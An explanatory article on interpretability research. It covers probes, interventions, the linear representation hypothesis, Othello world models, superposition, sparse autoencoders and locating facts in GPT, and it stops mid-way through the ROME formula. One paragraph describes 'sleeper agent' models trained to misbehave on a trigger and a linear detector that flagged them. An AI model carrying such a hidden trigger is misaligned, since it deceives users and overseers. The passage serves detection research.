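# Structural Hypotheses in Interpretability: How Researchers Assume Language Models Encode Syntax, Objects and Truth

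## What is a structural hypothesis about a neural network?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers the network runs on. Anyone with a copy can look up each of these numbers and record every intermediate result while the network processes a sentence. It is much harder to tell how those results relate to the sentence's grammar, the people it mentions or whether it is true. The field of interpretability works on this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's mechanistic branch as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

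A structural hypothesis is an assumption about the form in which a neural network holds some information. For example, a researcher looking for a parse tree (a diagram of a sentence's grammar) has to decide what the tree would look like among vectors of numbers. It could show up as distances between the vectors for different words, or as the work of one component that links each verb to its subject. The term "structural hypothesis" is descriptive and has no settled technical use. Researchers more often name a particular case, such as the linear representation hypothesis (that networks encode features as directions), or speak generally of information-encoding assumptions. Barez and colleagues list four "core hypotheses" of the field and add that none of them yet has rigorous proof.

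### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its row in a large table. This row is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The network's tables and matrices are its weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations.

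Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the design through the residual stream, the running vector that the network keeps for each token. Every layer adds to this vector in two steps. If x is the vector at the start of a layer, then

x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + feed-forward output

and x″ goes on to the next layer. (A rescaling step before each block complicates the picture only slightly.) The vector at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers below have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because that last matrix is linear, the score for a word is also a sum, with one term for each component, so a researcher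 can measure how much a given component contributed directly to a prediction.

Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head compares a "query" vector at i with a "key" vector at each position j up to and including i, and uses the results to give each j a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by its own matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at i. In "Anna poured the tea because she", a head working at "she" might give "Anna" a weight of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other words. No head in a model of this type can use later positions, so the vector at the first word of a sentence cannot depend on how the sentence ends. Information about a whole sentence can only collect towards its end, which is one reason researchers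 often examine the full stop.

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to treat individual neurons as meaningful units. The same reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate all of them together, adjust the neighbouring weights to undo the rotation, and leave the network's output unchanged. Even neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as Barez and colleagues note, so researchers have turned towards patterns that spread over many coordinates.

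### Four choices in one claim

To take an invented but typical example, a paper might claim that the activation at the full stop, in a middle layer, encodes the sentence's truth as a direction, and that later layers use it. This claim combines four choices into what looks like one finding, and any of them could be wrong while the others hold.

The target is truth, but in most collections of test sentences, the true ones also differ from the false ones in other ways. They may be more familiar, or contain the word "not" less often. To test whether truth is the right target, a researcher writes sentences in which truth doesn't coincide with these other properties, some true but odd and some false but familiar. If the supposed truth signal tracks familiarity instead, the claim has the wrong target.

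A site consists of a layer, a token position and a component. In this example, the site is the residual stream at the full stop in a middle layer. The claim is wrong about the site if no reasonable method can recover truth from that vector, but one can recover it from another vector, such as the one at the last noun.

The claim about form is that a single fixed direction separates true sentences from false ones. Site and form are easy to confuse. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) sort the causal literature by the unit on which researchers intervene, which may be a single neuron, an attention head, the output of a full layer, or a direction that lines up with no neuron. Two researchers can agree on the layer and the full stop but disagree about whether one neuron or a combination of hundreds carries the information. A direction that works for sentences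 about cities but fails for sentences about arithmetic would count against the claimed form, but not against the target or the site, since the vector might still encode the truth of both kinds of sentence in a more complex way.

The claim about use is that later layers use the truth signal at the full stop. If someone changes only that signal and the model's answers stay the same, that is strong evidence against the claim. It does not rule the claim out, because the model may carry the same information by a second route.

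### Probes

Researchers test the first three choices mostly with probes. A probe is a small classifier or regression model trained on labelled examples to predict the target from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by the matching coordinate of a learned vector w and adds up the products.

Suppose the activation at the full stop is two-dimensional, with h = (3, 1), and the trained probe has w = (1, −1). The score is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. If positive scores stand for "true", the probe classifies this sentence as true, and the usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives about 0.88. A sentence with activation (1, 3) scores −2 and is classified as false. A linear probe measures only position along one direction, so moving at right angles to that direction, as from (3, 1) to (5, 3), leaves the score at 2.

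Researchers test a probe on examples left out of its training. Even then, a high score can reflect the power of the classifier more than the content of the activations. Barez and colleagues recommend checking for this with a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher assigns random labels to the inputs, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is called selectivity. A probe with 95% accuracy on real labels and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 93% on the random labels, it would be hard to tell whether it had found anything in the activations or had only memorised its examples. The risk grows with the complexity of the probe, so the usual advice is to start with a linear probe and to be cautious when only a non-linear one succeeds.

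### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. Mueller and colleagues express this comparison as an indirect effect, which is the difference between a chosen measure of the output when the activation has its natural value and the same measure when it has a substituted value. If the model gives the answer "true" a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.4 after the substitution, the effect is 0.5.

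The two-dimensional example can show the common ways of choosing the new value.

| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: remove the part of h that lies along w | (3, 1) − (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Steering: add a multiple of w, here −2 | (3, 1) + (−2, 2) | (1, 3) | −2 |
| Patching: replace the part along w with that from another input, here (1, 5) | (2, 2) + (−2, 2) | (0, 4) | −4 |

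Researchers use erasure to test what happens when the information is missing. In steering, they set its strength, often along a direction found by subtracting the average activation for one class of inputs from the average for the other. In patching, they replace the current value with one the model computed for a real input. They also patch whole vectors, which here would mean replacing (3, 1) with (1, 5). This changes everything else the vector holds along with the target.

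### Why a good probe score does not show use

Suppose the next layer only adds the activation's two coordinates. For (3, 1) the sum is 4. After erasure the activation is (2, 2), and the sum is still 4. The probe could classify every sentence correctly even though erasing the information does not change the model's later computation. Researchers could not learn this from the probe's accuracy, because the probe is a separate classifier that the model never runs.

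Formation, the claim that a feature can be read from an activation, is therefore distinct from use, the claim that the model's later computation relies on that feature. Probes provide evidence about formation. In real networks, a feature can easily be readable but unused, because activations retain a great deal of information about the input, including leftovers from earlier steps that no later component needs.

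For some purposes, such as monitoring, it is enough that a model forms a representation, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. The detector was a single direction in the models' activations, built from pairs such as the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the detector's success is weak evidence about which direction, if any, the misbehaviour depended on.

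Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a piece of information, but their results can mislead. The output may stay the same because a backup route supplied the same information. If the output changes, the intervention may have disturbed something besides the target, or pushed the activation to values that the model never produces by itself and that disrupt its later layers. Successful steering is evidence that moving activations along a direction affects the model's behaviour, but it falls well short of explaining how the model produces that behaviour.

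### Harding's three criteria

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an activation. Explanations of behaviour need a stronger sense, in which some part of a model represents a property and the output would have been different if it had not represented that property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept for this stronger sense and turned them into tests. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

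A successful probe shows that the information condition is met, meaning that the pattern of activations across many inputs carries information about the property. The probe's expected loss is an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains about the property once the activation is known. If half the sentences are true, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about truth. This guarantee applies to the whole pattern. A single vector such as (3, 1) is uninformative without a way of decoding it, such as a probe.

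Use adds the causal condition that the system draws on this information to perform its task. To test this, researchers intervene to make the property less certain and check whether the output gets worse. In the running example, erasure moves the probe's probability from 0.88 to 0.5, which raises its uncertainty from about 0.53 bits to the maximum of 1 bit. Harding also requires the intervention to leave other properties roughly as they were, and illustrates the point with BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". Suppose that erasing information about singular and plural makes the two forms equally likely. This would show that BERT used grammatical number only if the erasure did not also disrupt what the activation held about the structure of the sentence. To rule that out, researchers can train probes for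 the rival properties too and check that their predictions barely change.

Misrepresentation, the least familiar of the three, means that a component that represents a property must be able to get it wrong on some input. This differs from holding no information, and it matters because researchers often want to explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone blames the error on the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would shift the activation until part-of-speech probes move towards "noun", while holding other properties steady. If the explanation is right, the probability of "grammatical" should rise. A probe score alone could only show that the activation looked verb-like. Patching in an activation from another sentence would not settle the matter either, since it shows the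 effect of the value the component held there, which may not be the correct value for this sentence.

In practice, none of these tests gives a definite yes or no. Researchers cannot check every rival property, and some rivals may be so closely correlated with the target that no intervention separates them. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of the two the activation represents, and treats representation in general as a matter of degree. For the claim about truth at the full stop, familiarity could well be a rival of this kind.

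The test of use is also difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information. Harding's definition therefore requires the intervention to work against every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Which probes are plausible remains an open problem, and any answer depends on an assumption about the form of encoding. Iterative nullspace projection, a widely used erasure method, assumes that the encoding is linear. It trains a linear probe, removes the directions that the probe uses, and repeats until linear probes fail. In the paper that introduced the method, a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. If the model's later layers can also recover it, an unchanged output after the erasure is no evidence that they ignore the property.

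## Are features encoded as linear directions?

Linear probes, steering vectors and iterative nullspace projection all rely on the assumption that the network's encoding is linear. Researchers usually justify this assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space. In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that someone tries to measure in the activations or change by intervening on them.

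The idea that features are encoded as linear directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined word vectors from a recurrent network, an earlier design that reads a text one word at a time. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector stood for the change from female to male. The pattern turned out to be inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of such analogies on some tests but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

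### Strong, weak and causal versions

The current wording of the linear representation hypothesis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the hypothesis can be read in two ways. Under the strong version, networks represent all their features as directions, so a single feature with a different encoding refutes it. Under the weak version, they represent some features this way.

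Also in 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch started from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguished three claims about linear encoding. The subspace claim is that the difference between the two words points the same way for every pair, so "queen" minus "king" has the same direction as "woman" minus "man". The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept, and the intervention claim is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output. They proved that a suitable inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles in a space, unifies the three claims. Under this inner product, the directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles.

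They found this pattern in the last layer of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, for gender, translation and several other concepts, but not for the relation of a part to its whole. The right angles are weak evidence on their own because, as later critics noted, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Stating the claim for one feature at a time

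Most papers rely on the weak version, and Lee and colleagues argue that no result could refute it. If researchers find a feature that is encoded non-linearly, a defender can always reply that the weak version applies only to some features.

The weak version, that some features are linear, is true if even one good example exists. When researchers use it to predict that the next feature will be linear too, earlier examples give them only limited support. One paper on "gender" may study the step from "king" to "queen", while another studies stereotypes about nurses in whole sentences. A result on one model also may not hold for a successor with different training data.

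Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim name a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. Let h(x) be the activation at that location for input x, and f(x) the true value of the feature. The model represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

average over the dataset of loss(W·h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance. If the loss is 1 for each wrong classification and 0 for each right one, the condition says that a linear probe's error rate is at most ε. This covers formation only. To claim use, a researcher must also specify an intervention on h(x) and show that the output changes as it would if the feature had changed.

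A claim in this form is an improvement because it can turn out to be false. It still leaves much to the researcher's judgement, since whether a probe with a 20% error rate passes depends on the choice of ε, and the researcher can describe the feature in any way under this definition.

The survey also shows that researchers use the hypothesis more often than they test it. Its table of the literature lists 38 papers that use the hypothesis to justify a linear method and 5 that derive theoretical results from it. One paper is in both groups, so the total is 42. The table lists 20 papers that test the hypothesis empirically, of which 11 report supporting examples, 6 report counterexamples, 2 run statistical tests and 1 studies when linear encoding occurs. A failed test for one feature would weaken the 38 papers' reason for not trying a non-linear method, but it would not invalidate their results.

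### Othello: the same activations with different labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe for each tile to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so they concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

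*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) revisited the same network with different labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
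| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also reached 99.5% with linear probes for "mine" and "yours".

The gap arises because colour is the product of ownership and turn, c = o × t. Here o is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", t is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and c is +1 for black and −1 for white.

| Ownership o | Turn t | Colour c |
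|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (Black to move) | +1 (black) |
| −1 (yours) | +1 (Black to move) | −1 (white) |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (White to move) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (White to move) | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activation's two coordinates are o and t. A linear probe can read ownership perfectly from o. To read colour, it would need a score w₁o + w₂t + b that is positive in the first and last rows and negative in the two middle rows. Adding the scores for the first and last rows cancels the o and t terms and leaves 2b, so b must be positive. The scores for the two middle rows also add up to 2b, so b must be negative as well, which is impossible. No linear probe can therefore read colour, but a non-linear probe can do so by, in effect, multiplying o and t.

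The 75% ceiling fits this account. Just under half the tiles are empty on average over a game, so a probe that classified every empty tile correctly and assigned colours to the others at random would score about 73%.

To test whether the network uses its linear representation of the board, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for a chosen tile to the activations at each layer, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without an intervention to 0.10. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on the board state. It doesn't favour the linear description over the non-linear one, because the original editing method, which used a non-linear probe, did about as well, with 0.12 errors. The board state also doesn't fully explain the predictions, since from about the middle of the game the network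 often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable.

"Mine" and "yours" are natural categories for this network because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on colour itself. Researchers will not always have such a reason for choosing one description of a feature over another. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly. If researchers can redefine a feature until a linear probe succeeds, they are almost certain to find a linear encoding, so they need evidence besides the probe to support the redefined feature.

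### Features that need several dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that don't fit on any single direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another. If Monday is day 0, day k has the coordinates

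(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in the plane of the circle. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). On the first axis alone, Tuesday and Sunday coincide. The circle suits calendar arithmetic because moving forward a day means turning by 360/7, or about 51, degrees. Four days after Friday is day 4 + 4 = 8, and eight turns end at the same point as one turn, which is Tuesday.

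To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the weekday's token to the point on the circle for a different day, and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so there is no evidence that it uses the circle for this task.

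Engels and colleagues define when a feature such as the circle can be reduced to simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they count as two features. The circle can't be split into a cosine and a sine in this way, because knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine, and rotating the axes doesn't help. Real activations meet the definition only by degrees, so the researchers score how closely each candidate meets it.

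Whether the circle is a counterexample depends on the version of the hypothesis. It refutes the claim that every feature lies along one direction. But a linear probe can read the circle, since a single matrix turns the activation into the two coordinates. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their features linear in the sense that they occupy a low-dimensional subspace. Under the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, the answer would depend on how the feature is described. The circle would count as linear if the feature is a pair of coordinates, or a choice among seven days, because a straight line can separate each day's point from the other six, but not if the feature is a single number from 0 to 6.

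Lee and colleagues cite work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found spiral encodings of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B when these models did two-digit addition. A spiral combines a circle with a straight axis. If it made one turn for every ten numbers, 12 and 22 would be at the same angle but at different heights, so the angle would give the last digit and the height would give the approximate size. A linear probe for size would succeed on such a spiral but miss the circular part.

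### Steering along curves

Several papers from 2026 study manifolds, here meaning smooth curves or surfaces on which a model's activations lie. Curvature matters little for a probe that only separates two classes, but it can matter a lot for steering. The straight line from Tuesday to Friday cuts across the weekday circle, and its midpoint is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where ordinary inputs don't produce activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along the curve with steering along the straight line for every pair of days, using 50 interventions on each route. Steering along the curve moved the model's answers smoothly through the days in order, while steering along the line produced answers far from those the model normally gives.

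*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for numbers. Llama 3.2 1B received long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to predict the next one. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a bent line. Steering the activations straight from one mean to another also distorted the spread of the model's predictions, while steering them along the bent line largely preserved it.

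*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier methods for steering along a curve require labelled examples of each value and a prior decision about whether the values form a cycle or a sequence. Assuming a cycle or a sequence is also a structural hypothesis, and a more detailed one than assuming a direction. The paper's own method estimates the geometry without labelled examples or a prescribed cycle, but the tests so far are mainly on arithmetic tasks.

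Linear probes can read a feature even when the activations lie on a manifold. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening and disgusting a story was, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. The ratings and the activations formed low-dimensional shapes with a similar layout. Distances between the six emotions in the ratings correlated at 0.92 with the distances in the activations. Linear probes on the activations still predicted the ratings well. So a successful linear probe shows that a feature can be read along some direction, but the activation may not move along that direction when the feature changes.

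### Encodings that defeat a linear probe

In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a more radical departure from linear encoding in gated recurrent networks they had trained to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence but gave each position its own scale, so the size of the numbers distinguished one position from another. Researchers call this an onion representation.

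A toy version needs only one dimension. Let each token be +1 or −1, and let the network store a two-token sequence as the first token plus a tenth of the second. The four possible sequences give 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign of the stored number gives the first token. The second token is +1 at 1.1 and −0.9, and −1 at 0.9 and −1.1, so no single threshold separates its two values. A decoder has to work out the first token and subtract it before it can read the second.

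A single matrix can extract a weekday from the two dimensions that encode it, but no matrix can extract the information stored in an onion representation. The onion is therefore a counterexample to the strong version of the linear hypothesis, even if that version allows features to occupy subspaces of any dimension. However, it was found in recurrent networks on a copying task, so it doesn't show that large transformers store anything important in the same way.

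### Why networks might favour directions

Elhage and colleagues based their argument for linear directions on the network's design. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can respond to it after a single matrix multiplication, whereas most other encodings would take more than one step to decode. Nanda and colleagues add that each neuron can pick out a different set of linear features without extra computation. These advantages make linear encodings convenient, but they don't prove that training will find them. The argument also applies equally to features encoded as circles, because a matrix can extract two coordinates as easily as one.

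The training objective gives a second reason. Let h be the final activation and u the vector by which the model's last matrix scores a given word. For any two words, the softmax function then implies

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The right-hand side is a projection onto a fixed vector, so the contrast between "queen" and "king" is linear by construction at the last layer. In 2024, Yibo Jiang and colleagues showed, under simplifying assumptions about how text arises, that training on next-word prediction also encourages linear structure for the underlying concepts.

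Linear encoding also seems to depend on frequency in the training data. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single matrix could turn the activation for a subject into the activation for a related object, for example from a country to its capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training data and failed for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. The failures probably don't mean that the models hadn't learned the rarer facts, because earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well. Lee and colleagues caution that the link between frequency and linearity is so far a correlation.

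These explanations don't quite match the evidence. The proofs by Park, Jiang and their colleagues apply only to the last layer, just before the model scores the next word, but experiments mostly find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of truthfulness, refusal, flattery and similar traits in a 28-layer model, in which probes and steering both worked best at layer 15. The proofs can't justify a linear probe there. Results for sentiment and political leaning also peak in middle layers, and several of the non-linear encodings in the survey come from the last layer. Nobody has a satisfactory explanation for the mismatch. Part of it may be that the two literatures study different things, since the formula above concerns a choice between two next words, while political leaning is a property of a whole passage.

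### How many features fit

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use more directions than dimensions, which they called superposition, and that these directions can overlap slightly because only a few features are active at once.

For example, three features can be encoded as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting onto its own direction gives 1 and projecting onto each of the others gives −0.5, so a threshold at zero identifies it. If two are active with strength 1, the projection onto each one's direction is only 0.5, because the other interferes. The interference gets worse as more features are active together.

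*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a model needs to store a given number of features. It splits the hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each strength to within a small error. If there are m possible features and at most k are active at a time, the number of dimensions required, up to constant factors, is as follows:

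| How one may read the features | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Any method, including non-linear ones | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear probes only | k² log m are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

The k² comes from interference. The total error from k active features stays below ε if each contributes less than ε/k. Random vectors in d dimensions overlap by roughly √(log m / d), and setting this equal to ε/k gives d ≈ k² log m / ε².

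The number of possible features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition hypothesis. In the k² log m formula, squaring m, the number of possible features, only doubles the required dimensions, but doubling k, the number active at once, quadruples them. These theorems show what is possible with well-chosen vectors, but not whether training finds them.

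Garg and colleagues also show that the vector that writes a feature into the activation can differ from the best probe for it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it detects "cat" perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would both add "cat" and subtract "happy". A good probe direction can therefore be a poor steering direction even when the encoding is perfectly linear.

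### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores thousands of features in superposition, researchers can't write a labelled dataset for each one. A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions without labels. It is a small network that learns two matrices, E and D, by minimising

‖h − D·ReLU(E·h)‖² + λ × (number of active elements)

over many activations h. E computes a strength for each of a large number of elements, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. D then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector per element, each multiplied by its strength. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many elements at once. In practice researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty, because training requires a function with usable slopes.

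In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used the method to find an element in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing the element's strength made the model write about the bridge.

Such results support the weak version but provide little evidence about the strong one, because a sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of directions whatever the true encoding is. Good reconstruction does not settle the question either, since an autoencoder with enough elements could assign a separate element to every activation in its training set and reconstruct them all without finding any structure.

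Two autoencoder elements could span the plane of the weekday circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every day. The sparsity penalty discourages that, so the autoencoder tends to learn many similar elements instead, each covering part of the circle. Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping elements that point in similar directions. They formed 1,000 groups for GPT-2, and the ones for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th in their test for irreducible features. They could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, and they do not know whether features like the circle are rare or their method misses them.

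They found the plane this way in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and interventions with it still worked in layer 6, where a probe trained directly on layer 8 had almost no effect. The useful unit here was the plane built from the autoencoder's directions, rather than the individual directions.

### The case against the strong version

Few researchers now defend the claim that every feature is a single direction. A common reply to the circle is to let features occupy small subspaces. Engels and colleagues restate superposition this way, describing the activation as a sum of many low-dimensional features that cannot be reduced further. The hypothesis keeps most of its usefulness, because researchers can still add features together and study them separately. But it becomes harder to refute, because a large enough subspace can contain any shape. The claim therefore has content only if the subspaces are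 small and researchers can vary their contents independently.

A second reply, based on the Othello work, is that a feature may look non-linear because the researcher chose the wrong feature, as Li and colleagues did with colour. This is a fair warning about any single negative result, but it fails as a general defence unless researchers can identify a network's features without already assuming they are linear. Otherwise, they could dismiss every non-linear result as a mistake about the feature.

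Steering failures provide more practical evidence. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences in activations between examples with and without a behaviour pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction approximates the behaviour poorly. *Curveball Steering* (2026) draws a similar conclusion and reports better results from steering along curved paths. Braun's results fit a curved encoding, but they would also fit a dataset that groups several behaviours under one label, each with its own direction.

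The most basic objection is that a system can behave according to a rule without storing the rule anywhere. A chess program that searches through thousands of continuations will prefer one move to another, but no part of it stores that preference until the search is finished. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. If a language model's knowledge of something is tacit, there may be no direction, circle or onion to find. Defenders can reasonably reply that the hypothesis covers only the intermediate results that a network does store. But then a complete list of those results wouldn't fully explain the model, because it would leave out the non-linear steps that produce each result from earlier ones.

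## Is information held in activations, in weights or at particular words?

Given the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable language model will predict "basketball". The prompt doesn't mention basketball, so the link between the name and the sport must come from the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are computed anew for each input. When the model processes this prompt, the residual stream at "Jordan" may encode basketball, and a probe could find it there. "The model stores this fact" can therefore be a claim about weights or about activations.

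Neel Nanda, who led the Othello study of "mine" and "yours", describes how a model recalls facts about Michael Jordan in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the information that the previous one was "Michael". In response to this combination, feed-forward layers add facts about the player to the residual stream, including basketball and Chicago, before the text shows which fact is needed. Later, at "of", the model retrieves the sport. A probe for basketball at "Jordan" could therefore succeed even in a sentence about the player's shoes.

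### Feed-forward layers as memories

Nanda compares the feed-forward layers to a database lookup. The idea goes back to work by Mor Geva and colleagues in 2021, who described these layers as key-value memories. For an input vector x, a feed-forward layer computes

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here kᵢ is the vector of weights into neuron i, vᵢ is the vector of weights out of it, and σ is the layer's non-linear function. kᵢ acts as a key and vᵢ as its value. The better x matches kᵢ, the more of vᵢ the layer adds to the residual stream. If k₁ matched the vector for "Michael Jordan" and v₁ pointed in the direction for basketball, neuron 1 would store the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball.

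Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, also use the idea of a memory, but they treat the layer's second matrix as one memory rather than each neuron as a separate one. The key is the whole pattern of neuron strengths, which the matrix turns into a value. Suppose "Michael Jordan" produces the strengths (0.6, 0.8) on two neurons and another athlete's name produces (0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both names, so neither stores either athlete's sport by itself, but the matrix can still return a different sport for each pattern.

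### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a form of patching, to find the layers a model uses to recall a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run they recorded all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" regains much of its probability, the restored activation carries information that matters for the answer.

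Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

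Meng and colleagues then froze the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. Information restored in the lowest layers apparently has to pass through the middle feed-forward layers to have much effect. They concluded that these middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and conjectured that any one of them could store a given fact equally well.

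### Writing a new fact into a matrix

To test the theory on weights, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one matrix W so that the key k for a subject returns a new value v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

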